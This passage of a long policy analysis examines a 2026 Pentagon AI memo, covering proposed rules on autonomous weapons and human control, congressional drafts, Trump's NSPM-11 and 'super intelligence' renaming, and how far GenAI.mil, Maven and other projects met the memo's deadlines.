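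His least familiar argument is that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. On this view, careful testing protects military power as well as civilians. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported the letter, but Hegseth doesn't seem to have answered it publicly.

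### What Congress might put into law

On 10 June, without waiting for the new directive, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027, which would write the current directive's review process into law. If Congress passes the bill, neither Hegseth nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive that process unless the law allowed it.

The committee took most of the text from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out more of what that involves:

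- people must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its attack;
- the system must have a fail-safe way to return to manual control;
- it must give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- it must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These rules would be stricter than the current directive. If Congress means continuous supervision, the rules could prohibit a drone that keeps selecting targets after an enemy jams its radio link. The records would also help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab.

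The committee would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a database of failures and near misses. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and isn't trying to stop autonomous weapons. It would make the central testing office responsible for checking these weapons, even though Hegseth has halved that office's staff and the Pentagon wants to cut its budget by two-thirds.

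The House Armed Services Committee's draft would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to also cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development and operational planning. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight but worried that the government would be slow to loosen the limits as AI improved.

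Neither committee's provisions appear to have become law by early December. They would work better together, since the Senate's text mainly concerns autonomous weapons and the House's text covers the software used to plan strikes with any kind of weapon.

### How analysts would rewrite the rules

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the directive cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software directing many munitions. CSIS argues that the existing definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If software chooses the target, picks the drone and orders the attack, calling only the drone a weapon leaves out the software that makes the decision.

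This would bring future kill-chain agents under the directive. But it might not cover a Maven recommendation that an officer must approve, because the software can't attack by itself. CSIS also suggests covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include Maven and perhaps a program that schedules fuel trucks. If every such program needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, the review would either cause delays or become a formality.

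Just Security recommends keeping the basic definitions and clarifying the difficult cases. Suppose a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for the separate tanks, or who is responsible if they attack something else. Just Security also recommends that the Pentagon decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. These are good questions, but clearer weapon categories won't ensure that anyone tests the software that proposes targets.

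In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to some urgent defensive uses. Unlike "appropriate" judgment, five seconds is easy to measure. But it is only enough time to stop an obvious mistake, not to check whether a building is still a barracks, and the rule could encourage officers to treat five seconds as sufficient.

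Wondrasek describes safeguards proposed by Eli Talbert that would be easier to adopt. An analyst should identify the target, and a separate commander should authorize the attack. The analyst should record an initial judgment before seeing the AI's confidence level, then write one sentence explaining the choice. These steps would make it harder to approve a target without thinking and would leave a record for investigators. They would also take time, especially in a campaign with 1,000 targets a day, so the Pentagon should test how many errors they catch.

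The House committee's proposal seems the best starting point, because it covers the AI the military already relies on without calling every planning program a weapon. The Pentagon could then base the checks on the danger, with light ones for software that estimates fuel needs and much stricter ones for software that recommends people or buildings to attack.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced another part of his plan, a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech to the military at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it would speed up the whole military's adoption of drones and robots. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the 12th combatant command.

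The idea grew out of the failure of Replicator, an earlier program to field thousands of drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon has since requested about $54 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. In April, Hegseth was planning a smaller command beneath an existing one. The Senate committee's draft also includes a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the basic idea has support in Congress.

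A full combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the Pentagon isn't waiting for it. A 30 November memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 to send Trump a choice for the first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

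The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable "unmanned capabilities" quickly. Unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous, since a person can fly a drone by remote control and choose every target. But one person can't control thousands of drones that way, and enemy jamming can cut their links, so a command that fields them will want more autonomy. Its commander would have to follow Directive 3000.09 like any other commander. By October 2027, the Pentagon should have updated the directive and finished the first annual review.

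## How does the memo fit the Department of War renaming and Trump's AI policy?

Hegseth signed the January memo as "Secretary of War", a title President Trump had given him in an executive order of 5 September 2025. The order revived the name Department of War as a "secondary title" for the Department of Defense.

### What the new name changed in law

The renaming changed very little. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), lets officials use the new titles in letters, public statements, ceremonies and the executive branch's "non-statutory documents". Other agencies must accept the titles unless they would cause confusion about legal or international obligations. Statutory references to the Department of Defense and its secretary still control until Congress changes them.

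Legally, the January memo is an order from the secretary of defense. Hegseth's new title gives him no extra authority over the services or their budgets, and a court hearing a challenge to one of his orders would judge it by the secretary of defense's powers.

Trump gave Hegseth 60 days to recommend how to make the name permanent, including any legislation. The House passed a defense bill containing the change by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). Democrats also objected to the bill's spending and social policy provisions, so the close vote doesn't show how the House divided over the name. In late November, Vincent noted that the formal change still needed an act of Congress.

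Trump's reasons for the name were partly historical. George Washington signed the bill creating the War Department in 1789, and the country won the War of 1812 and both world wars under that name. For most of that time, the War Department was narrower than today's Pentagon because the Navy had its own department from 1798. Trump also wanted the name to show that the country was willing to fight and win wars, "not just to defend", and to make adversaries take that willingness seriously.

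At the signing, Hegseth said Trump was "restoring the warrior ethos" and promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", News From The States reported. That promise fits awkwardly with the AI policy Hegseth issued the following January, which makes lawfulness the main limit on how the military may use a model and so depends on the department taking legality seriously.

### Which wartime phrases carry orders?

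In the memo, Hegseth tells the department to carry out the AI strategy "with the Warrior Ethos" and refers to its new "wartime footing". One way to tell whether such phrases add anything to the orders is to ask whether anyone would act differently without them.

No instruction in the memo depends on the phrase "Warrior Ethos". Hegseth also wants to "weaponize learning speed", but the order that follows, for the CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy their tools, doesn't depend on that phrase either. He calls for a "Wartime CDAO", then asks the office to make full use of powers it already has by statute or delegation. On the last page he says his expectations must become "AI fitness standards" for the force, but he sets no AI test or passing score.

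The instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war," written before the war with Iran began, is different because it could change a decision without changing anyone's powers. In peacetime, a security official who finds a minor fault in a planning tool might make the supplier spend two weeks fixing it before approving the tool. Under Hegseth's instruction, the official might approve the tool and let the supplier fix it later. But war can also be a reason for more care, since an enemy is actively looking for such faults.

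The emphasis on lethality predates the department's new name. The Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy, issued during Trump's first term, called for a "more lethal" force, and the Biden administration's 2023 AI strategy promised faster kill chains.

### The policies behind the memo

Hegseth names four of Trump's policies in the Department of War memo. Two others aren't named, but his orders closely follow them.

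| Trump's policy | Named in the memo? | Matching part of the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Yes | The aim of AI "dominance" |
| Defense acquisition order, April 2025 | No | Faster contracting and fewer internal rules |
| One Big Beautiful Bill, July 2025 | Yes | Money for immediate use |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Secure data centers, allies and wider adoption |
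| Order on ideological bias in AI, July 2025 | No | Benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Yes | Access to computing power for science |

Hegseth opens the memo by quoting Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance. Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order a few days before issuing that one, according to *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025), a law firm's alert. In Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Pentagon's Ethical Principles and its Responsible AI Pathway date from 2020 and 2022, before Biden's order, so this review didn't threaten them directly.

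The April 2025 order directed the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and faster types of contracts, and to cut its internal purchasing rules. Hegseth's attack on "blockers" applies the same approach to AI and extends it to testing, data and hiring.

Trump released the AI Action Plan with three executive orders on 23 July 2025, according to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (Pozza, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions, according to *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). It recommended that the Pentagon train staff, automate more office work, build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centers.

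Hegseth's promise to help write standards for "new secure datacenters" comes almost directly from this plan. Two of his projects, Ender's Foundry and Enterprise Agents, relate to the proving ground and the automation of office work. But the plan also recommended that the Pentagon keep refining its Responsible AI frameworks and toolkits, and that the government invest in ways to evaluate AI. Hegseth describes his memo as "aligned" with the plan but omits these recommendations. His contempt for the old idea of Responsible AI therefore doesn't come solely from the president's policy.

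Hegseth also went further than Trump on bias. The July 2025 order covers the language models that agencies buy and calls for contract terms that can hold vendors financially accountable, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems, but instead of asking for any, Hegseth made objectivity a "primary" criterion for the military's models.

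The One Big Beautiful Bill included roughly $150 billion for defense, which the department can spend until September 2029. Hegseth wants to use some of it to speed up AI work "in the immediate term". This money can help start projects, but Congress would have to fund them through ordinary budgets to keep them going.

The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI. In the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump introduced it as part of "a race for global technology dominance", and Hegseth shares this view of AI. The program's American Science and Security Platform is meant to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Hegseth wants his department to support and use it, but the Energy Department had barely started on the platform when he signed the memo, less than seven weeks after Trump introduced the program.

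### What framed Biden's approach

The Pentagon wrote its 2023 AI strategy under the 2022 National Defense Strategy. In the 2022 document, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin treated alliances as the country's greatest strategic advantage and counted defending democratic values among its basic interests. In the January memo, Hegseth gives allies one sentence, as a source of "access, capabilities, investments, and insights", and doesn't mention democratic values.

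If American commanders expect to fight beside allies, American and allied systems need to be able to exchange data, and allied governments need to be confident that American AI won't break allied rules. Hegseth's preference for open architectures could help with data exchange, but the memo doesn't address allied governments' need for that confidence.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, was similar in spirit to the 2023 strategy. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. For example, the framework barred agencies from taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons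 and from tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The minimum practices included testing a system in realistic conditions.

Trump didn't rescind NSM-25 until 5 June 2026, so it appears to have been formally in force when Hegseth signed his memo. A secretary can't override a president's memorandum, and Hegseth's order to bring existing AI guidance into line covered only guidance "at the Department". Until June, the Pentagon had to respect the framework's limits while Hegseth pressed it to deploy new models within 30 days. His memo doesn't mention this conflict.

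### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House text rests on four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and make frontier models widely available.
- Adaptation: they start with commercial or open-source AI and build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: they make sure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no vendor can disable them.
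- Accountability: commanders and agency heads answer for keeping the use of AI within the law.

The adoption pillar closely resembles Hegseth's memo, while adaptation is closer to the 2023 rule of using existing tools or buying commercial ones before building new ones.

Trump set two rounds of deadlines, 90 and 120 days after he signed. Some are for the Pentagon and others for several agencies together.

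| | Due 3 September 2026 | Due 3 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A revised Directive 3000.09, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and a classified annex | A joint strategy for managing AI risks |
| Models and computing | A roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | Faster buying from several vendors, and the first exchanges of data and models between agencies |
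| Testing and security | | Standard testing methods, and partnerships to protect companies' models |
| People | | A training curriculum, and first steps toward a reserve of outside experts |

Hegseth's memo has nothing comparable to the assurance pillar. Trump defines each of the pillar's terms. For an AI agent that orders spare parts, reliability means sending the right parts under normal conditions. Robustness means still doing so when a base's records are incomplete. Controllability means staff can see what the agent is ordering and correct it. These requirements overlap with the 2020 principles that AI be reliable and governable, which Hegseth's definition of Responsible AI had left out.

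Steerability, the fourth term, means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues chosen goals, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The president has told the department to make sure that every system it adopts is designed to be steerable, so Hegseth's earlier tolerance of "imperfect alignment" should not be read as permission to use badly behaved models.

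Trump also calls for "rigorous" testing. The director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), must submit standard testing methods to two White House officials. The only tests Hegseth had ordered for models were his objectivity benchmarks. But the test range and the research on controllable AI both depend on Congress for funding.

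### Is NSPM-11 a break with Biden's policy?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dangerous dependence on single vendors. The charge about vendors is partly unfair, because the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the product it found hard to give up, only in March 2025, when Trump was already president.

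Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon policy official, sees "more continuity than change" in the memorandum, which he and Vinh Nguyen assessed for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz points out that experts from both parties have long wanted commanders to be responsible for how they use AI, and that Biden's memorandum reflected this view. He worries about trust, because accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect the courts and Congress, and he doubts that many people expect this of the current White House.

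Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, focuses on the government's dependence on companies. The government can't build frontier models itself, so it uses contracts to get some control over them. Under Biden, a civilian standards institute tested frontier models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. Nguyen expects Trump's approach to bring testing inside the national security agencies and make assurance a condition of sale. In his view, the memorandum requires speed without sacrificing safeguards. If he is right, Trump is closer on this point to the Pentagon's 2023 strategy than to Hegseth, who said he would accept more risk to move faster.

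Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards on AI into law rather than let the executive set the limits alone. The case for this grew stronger when Trump dropped NSM-25's framework, including its rule on nuclear weapons. Other policies may still keep people in nuclear decisions, but a president can change those too. The Senate committee's draft defense act would put a nuclear ban into law.

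EPIC is much more critical, arguing that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. It also objects to Trump's references to the privacy of "American citizens", since US privacy law also protects many noncitizens. NSPM-11 can't remove anyone's legal rights, but officials who took its wording literally might give permanent residents less protection than citizens.

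Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) takes a position between those of Horowitz and EPIC. It calls the ban on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance one of the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy on AI, but finds no special oversight body or reporting requirement to enforce it. NSPM-11 requires agency heads to report to the White House any exceptions for banned vendors, but not staff misuse of AI for surveillance.

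Horowitz and EPIC disagree partly because they are comparing different things. The two memorandums have similar principles, but Biden's came with procedures and Trump's mostly left them for later. EPIC was right that NSPM-11 contained no framework for such procedures in June, but the governance policy Trump ordered, due in September, could fill much of the gap. He asked for it to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those already require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI.

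### From AI to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had suggested the change at the United Nations a week earlier because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers on "super" versus "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation.

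Trump's order defines "super intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including a program that predicts when a helicopter engine will fail. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the government's term "more aspirational than accurate".

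The order works much like the one on the Department of War. It changes the wording of letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but not of existing laws, regulations and contracts, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a law firm's alert. Trump again asked for a proposal to Congress within 60 days, this time from his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on how to define SI in law. The law firm warned that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards. That could be a nuisance for a defense contractor whose federal contracts refer to SI while its own compliance rules refer to AI.

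The Pentagon then renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The office got a new logo and web address and now wants an "SI-First" military, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the name showed that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". But the department also said the office's programs, contract competitions and partnerships would continue without interruption, so the renaming itself brought no new technology or mission.

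The public lost some information about who runs the programs. When Vincent asked later that month who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't say. An anonymous source told her that the Army colonel appointed to run it that summer had left the post. Trump's order didn't require the Pentagon to remove these details from its website, so it could have kept them there under the new name.

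## Has the Pentagon carried out what the memo ordered?

The office's website lists fewer names, which makes it harder to check whether anyone carried out Hegseth's orders. By early December 2026, almost eleven months after he signed the memo, all its fixed deadlines had passed. The department had put one of the seven pace-setting projects into wide use and publicly launched two others. For most of the deadlines, the public evidence is inconclusive.

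### The deadlines

| Due in 2026 | Order | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Components deliver their data catalogs to the CDAO | Not publicly known | In April the Air Force still had no self-service catalog for its whole organization |
| 8 February | Each component picks at least three follow-on projects | Not publicly known | In April the Department of the Air Force still wrote about identifying them as future work |
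| 8 February | Services and commands appoint AI Integration Leads | Not publicly known | The memo required no public announcement |
| 10 March | Components submit plans for AI staff | Not publicly known | The plans were for the under secretary for personnel to approve |
| 9 April | The CDAO establishes objectivity benchmarks | Not publicly known | In March the Pentagon was still looking for a system to test models |
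| 8 July | "Any lawful use" language goes into AI contracts | Not publicly known | The department demanded these terms but doesn't appear to have published a standard clause |
| 9 July | The seven projects give their first demonstrations | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry | Three projects had made visible progress by then |

A component could have met every deadline without outsiders hearing about it, because the catalogs, project lists and staffing plans were for offices inside the Pentagon. The lack of public information therefore doesn't mean that deadlines were probably missed. The Air Force's wording is only weak evidence, since the service may have chosen its first three projects on time and planned to add others, or staff may have written the passage before the deadline.

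According to Lopez, Hegseth told the CDAO to report at least monthly on how fast the projects deploy their tools. Those reports would be the most useful evidence, but if they exist, they are internal.

The only deadline that critics say the department missed is the one for the July demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had "missed its own deadline for initial demonstrations" and had made no statements about the projects' status. They don't cite a source for the missed deadline, which is hard for outsiders to confirm because the memo didn't require public demonstrations.

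Their second claim is too broad. The department publicly launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the deadline, and it has often published user numbers for GenAI.mil. But they seem to be right about most of the other projects. Since the department publicized a launch in June, it would also have had good reason to publicize a successful demonstration in July.

Officials don't appear to have contradicted Kane and Chaudhry since. In September, two of the officials responsible for the work gave an update at the DefenseTalks conference, where they reportedly discussed user numbers, computing power and the Iran campaign. Most likely, at least some of the seven projects had nothing ready to demonstrate by 9 July.

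### What the projects have produced

Swarm Forge has mostly involved drones, although the memo's description of it never mentioned them. In January, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first "kinetic drone swarm" on US soil, according to *Agent Network*, an August roundup by the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defense officials and contractors. The test was small, and because it took place in the same month as the memo, its planners had probably started work before the memo came out.

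The project's next event, Crucible 2, drew a record 133 submissions, and the CDAO chose 25 companies from them, according to ExecutiveGov. The CDAO scheduled the event for 22 to 26 June at the same base, with special operations commands among its partners. Some companies would demonstrate their systems and others would only watch, but all were to receive contracts to continue the work. The CDAO doesn't appear to have published any results, so we don't know which systems worked or whether any unit has adopted one.

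The plans for Agent Network are further along. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems, then give commanders options within seconds. For example, if an enemy missile launcher left its base, an agent might detect the movement, identify which American forces were in range and suggest several responses.

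The CDAO is leading the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. It builds on Palantir's software and on agent-coordination technology from Lumbra, a newer company.

The announcement also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders would make every decision, a point Hegseth had left open in January. But it announced only a launch. The department promised rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so most of the testing was presumably still to come.

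Much less is known about the other four:

- **Ender's Foundry:** the public descriptions still give its purpose, AI-based simulation, with no product or test.
- **Open Arsenal:** the CDAO named it as one of the projects that a June hackathon in San Diego would support. The Navy co-hosted the event, where troops and technology companies were to build working software in four days.
- **Project Grant:** in May, Andrew Mapes of the CDAO described it to Federal News Network in the memo's own words, so its meaning is no clearer than it was in January.
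- **Enterprise Agents:** the same hackathon was meant to support it, but its "playbook" for building agents doesn't appear to be public.

Some of this work may be classified, especially on the two intelligence projects. The Department of War planned to start by "enabling" all seven projects in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Hegseth didn't define "enabling", so the department could claim to have met that goal even for a project that had only hired a team.

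### GenAI.mil's first year

GenAI.mil is the clear success among the seven, though it started before the memo. It launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The department reported that posters appeared around the Pentagon and that Hegseth emailed the workforce, calling the platform "a giant step toward mass AI adoption".

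When Trump returned to office, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly experimental models the military had built itself. James Mazol, a deputy to Under Secretary Michael, gave that figure at the September conference (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

An official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users by 2 February. The number rose to 1.2 million in April and 1.5 million by mid-June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). On 22 September Mazol put the number at 1.7 million, or 57% of the three million people Hegseth wants to reach.

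GenAI.mil gained roughly 140,000 users a week in its first eight weeks and about 18,000 a week after that. Some slowdown was inevitable because the keenest people joined first. But almost two-thirds of the 1.7 million users had joined within about three weeks of Hegseth's signature, too soon for his monthly reviews to have made much difference. The site shows that the department can introduce a popular tool quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the memo's way of managing projects works.

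The user figures also conflict. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the site had 1.5 million daily users in June, but Mazol counted only about half a million near-daily users three months later. The June figure was probably the number of people who had ever used the site.

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported an even higher official figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, since a site can't have more users in a week than in its whole history. The department could resolve this by publishing weekly figures and defining "user".

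Google's Agent Designer, a tool for building AI agents, became available on the site in March. Within five weeks, military and civilian staff had created more than 100,000 agents for tasks such as analyzing images and drafting reports, according to Potomac Officers Club. By late June, the Department of War was reporting "hundreds of thousands" of agents.

The number of agents is less informative than the number of users, because a person can make an agent, try it once and forget it. It also grew faster than the department's ability to check the agents. In April, Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy for intelligence, praised his testing colleagues' work on evaluating the safety and reliability of workflows that include AI. His remark suggests they were still developing their methods when staff already had 100,000 agents.

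### What the user numbers show about military value

The best evidence in GenAI.mil's favor is that half a million people, about one-sixth of the workforce, use it almost every day. That is a high share for a site less than ten months old. People may log in once because of an order or a poster, but those who return daily have probably found it useful.

The site is used mostly for administrative work, however. The version of ChatGPT that the department added in August is for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of OpenAI's examples was filling out travel forms, DefenseScoop reported. An officer who spends less time on forms can spend more on training, but user numbers don't show whether officers do this or whether their plans have improved. The department says the site has cut many tasks "from months to days" but doesn't explain how it measured this.

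The best-known example, the XVIII Airborne Corps, reportedly wrote its operations orders in weeks instead of months, but it may be unusual because it is one of the units that receives help from the GenAI.mil Task Force. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, that places technical experts inside units to improve how they work with AI. If those experts helped with the orders, a unit that has only a login would be unlikely to get the same result.

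Popularity also raises a concern about computing capacity that the memo didn't anticipate. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted the department to save computing power by matching the size of each model to its job. Hegseth's plan to base funding largely on usage conflicts with that, because it gives teams little reason to send easy questions to a smaller model or discourage pointless ones. Adding cost per completed task to the measures would help.

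### New models and classified networks

There doesn't appear to be a public example of a new model reaching the GenAI.mil workforce within 30 days of its release. The closest is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took about eight weeks.

In February, the department announced a deal with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Staff got it on 31 August, more than six months after the deal, along with Grok, which Hegseth had promised for January. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) describes months of security testing before ChatGPT's release.

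The delay fails the memo's standard, but it suggests that the department didn't use the Barrier Removal Board to skip the security review. Later versions of ChatGPT and Grok should arrive much faster now that both companies' products have approval, and if they still take months, the 30-day rule isn't working.

Hegseth also wanted leading models for everyone "at all classification levels". GenAI.mil launched with approval for sensitive but unclassified information, and that had not changed by September. Mazol said that month that the department was "going to" extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and to special access programs, which have even tighter restrictions.

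Some staff already use commercial AI on classified networks through Maven and other systems, and the department signed agreements for more in the spring. CDO Magazine's *War Department Partners With Leading AI Firms to Expand Military AI Capabilities* (2026) lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic isn't among them. Even with these agreements, the department has much more to do before every cleared employee has a model.

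A shortage of secure computing power may slow this down. Mazol explained in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the department can't train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center. It has therefore asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program under which the government would own data centers and contractors would run them. Unlike the obstacles Hegseth attacked in January, this shortage can't be removed by a board's waiver.

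Secrecy rules are also slowing the data orders. In a memo dated 5 October, nine months after Hegseth told components to open up their data, Deputy Secretary Feinberg complained that classification procedures were still "trapping vital data in stovepipes" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Officials often classify information too highly, so people who need it can't see it. The CDAO's power to release data doesn't help them much, because it covers only users with the right clearances.

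Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help decide how secret information should be. The trial was to start within six months. The system could correct many mistakes, but it could also repeat one across thousands of documents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that releasing more information could also help adversaries combine facts that are harmless on their own, a danger that Hegseth's memo did not address.

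### Maven's growth

Maven has probably done more to spread AI in combat than any of the seven projects, though it isn't one of them. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the rise to the war with Iran, which showed commanders what the system could do and made them want it.

In March, Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by 30 September. The department doesn't appear to have announced that the change is complete. It raised the limit on Palantir's contract to more than $1 billion in 2025, before Hegseth wrote his memo.

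The services are still adding Maven users. A wider Marine Corps license took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven's new program status should make such purchases easier to sustain. It could also make Maven harder to replace, although Hegseth wants to be able to swap suppliers.

### How far have the services followed?

The Air Force's April 2026 strategy is the best public evidence of how a service has responded to the memo. It adopts Hegseth's main goals, and in the foreword, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told every leader to "dismantle barriers".

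The Air Force strategy also kept some concerns that Hegseth left out. It said AI staff should understand "the operational risks of unintended bias" and that new security and validation methods should make systems robust as well as quick to deploy. It also argued that treating AI as a job for the IT department would separate the technology from the people who understand the work. A maintenance chief, for example, knows which engine failures are worth predicting.

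Three months after Hegseth demanded fast execution, the Air Force had published a strategy explaining what it wants and why, but not the implementation plan that was supposed to explain how. The services have moved faster where the department gave them a finished product. All except the Coast Guard have made GenAI.mil their standard generative AI platform.

### Who runs the work?

The department thinks that moving the CDAO under Michael has sped up its work. Mapes said in May that one benefit was that the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff. He acknowledged the fear that the move would make AI a lower priority for the department, but said, "if anything, I think it's made it more prominent."

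Some evidence supports this. The department launched GenAI.mil less than four months after the move, and Michael's broader authority over the innovation offices probably makes disputes between them easier to settle. But Mapes was defending his own office's position, and he gave no figures comparing its speed before and after the move. Some of the gain may also have come from weakening the understaffed Responsible AI Division.

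By autumn it was harder to tell who was responsible for what. A September copy of the CDAO website listed nine leaders, including the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform. By late November the site listed only Stanley and Mapes, Vincent reported.

An anonymous source said that Maven's director had left less than four months after the Pentagon announced the appointment, and suggested that several other senior jobs were empty. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, said that reorganizing is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail."

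The department might have security reasons to protect some names, but it had published these for months. If the source is right, the vacancies matter more than the website. Hegseth's system depends on a single accountable leader for each project, and someone who leaves a project after a few months can't be held responsible for much of its outcome.

### How did the earlier strategies do?

None of this looks unusually bad compared with the department's earlier record. Defense One called the January memo the third such strategy in four years and its central demand, shared data, a four-year-old goal. The department issued its 2018 strategy before settling what staff and money the strategy needed. Eleven months after the 2023 strategy came out, the department was still unclear about the CDAO's responsibilities for data, and the council on responsible AI was about to stop meeting for most of a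 year.

The Pentagon has done much better on everyday use of AI in 2026. It made a generative AI tool available to more than a million people, which it hadn't done under any earlier strategy. Better commercial models and a war both helped, so Hegseth doesn't deserve all the credit, but his department bought the models and got people to use them.

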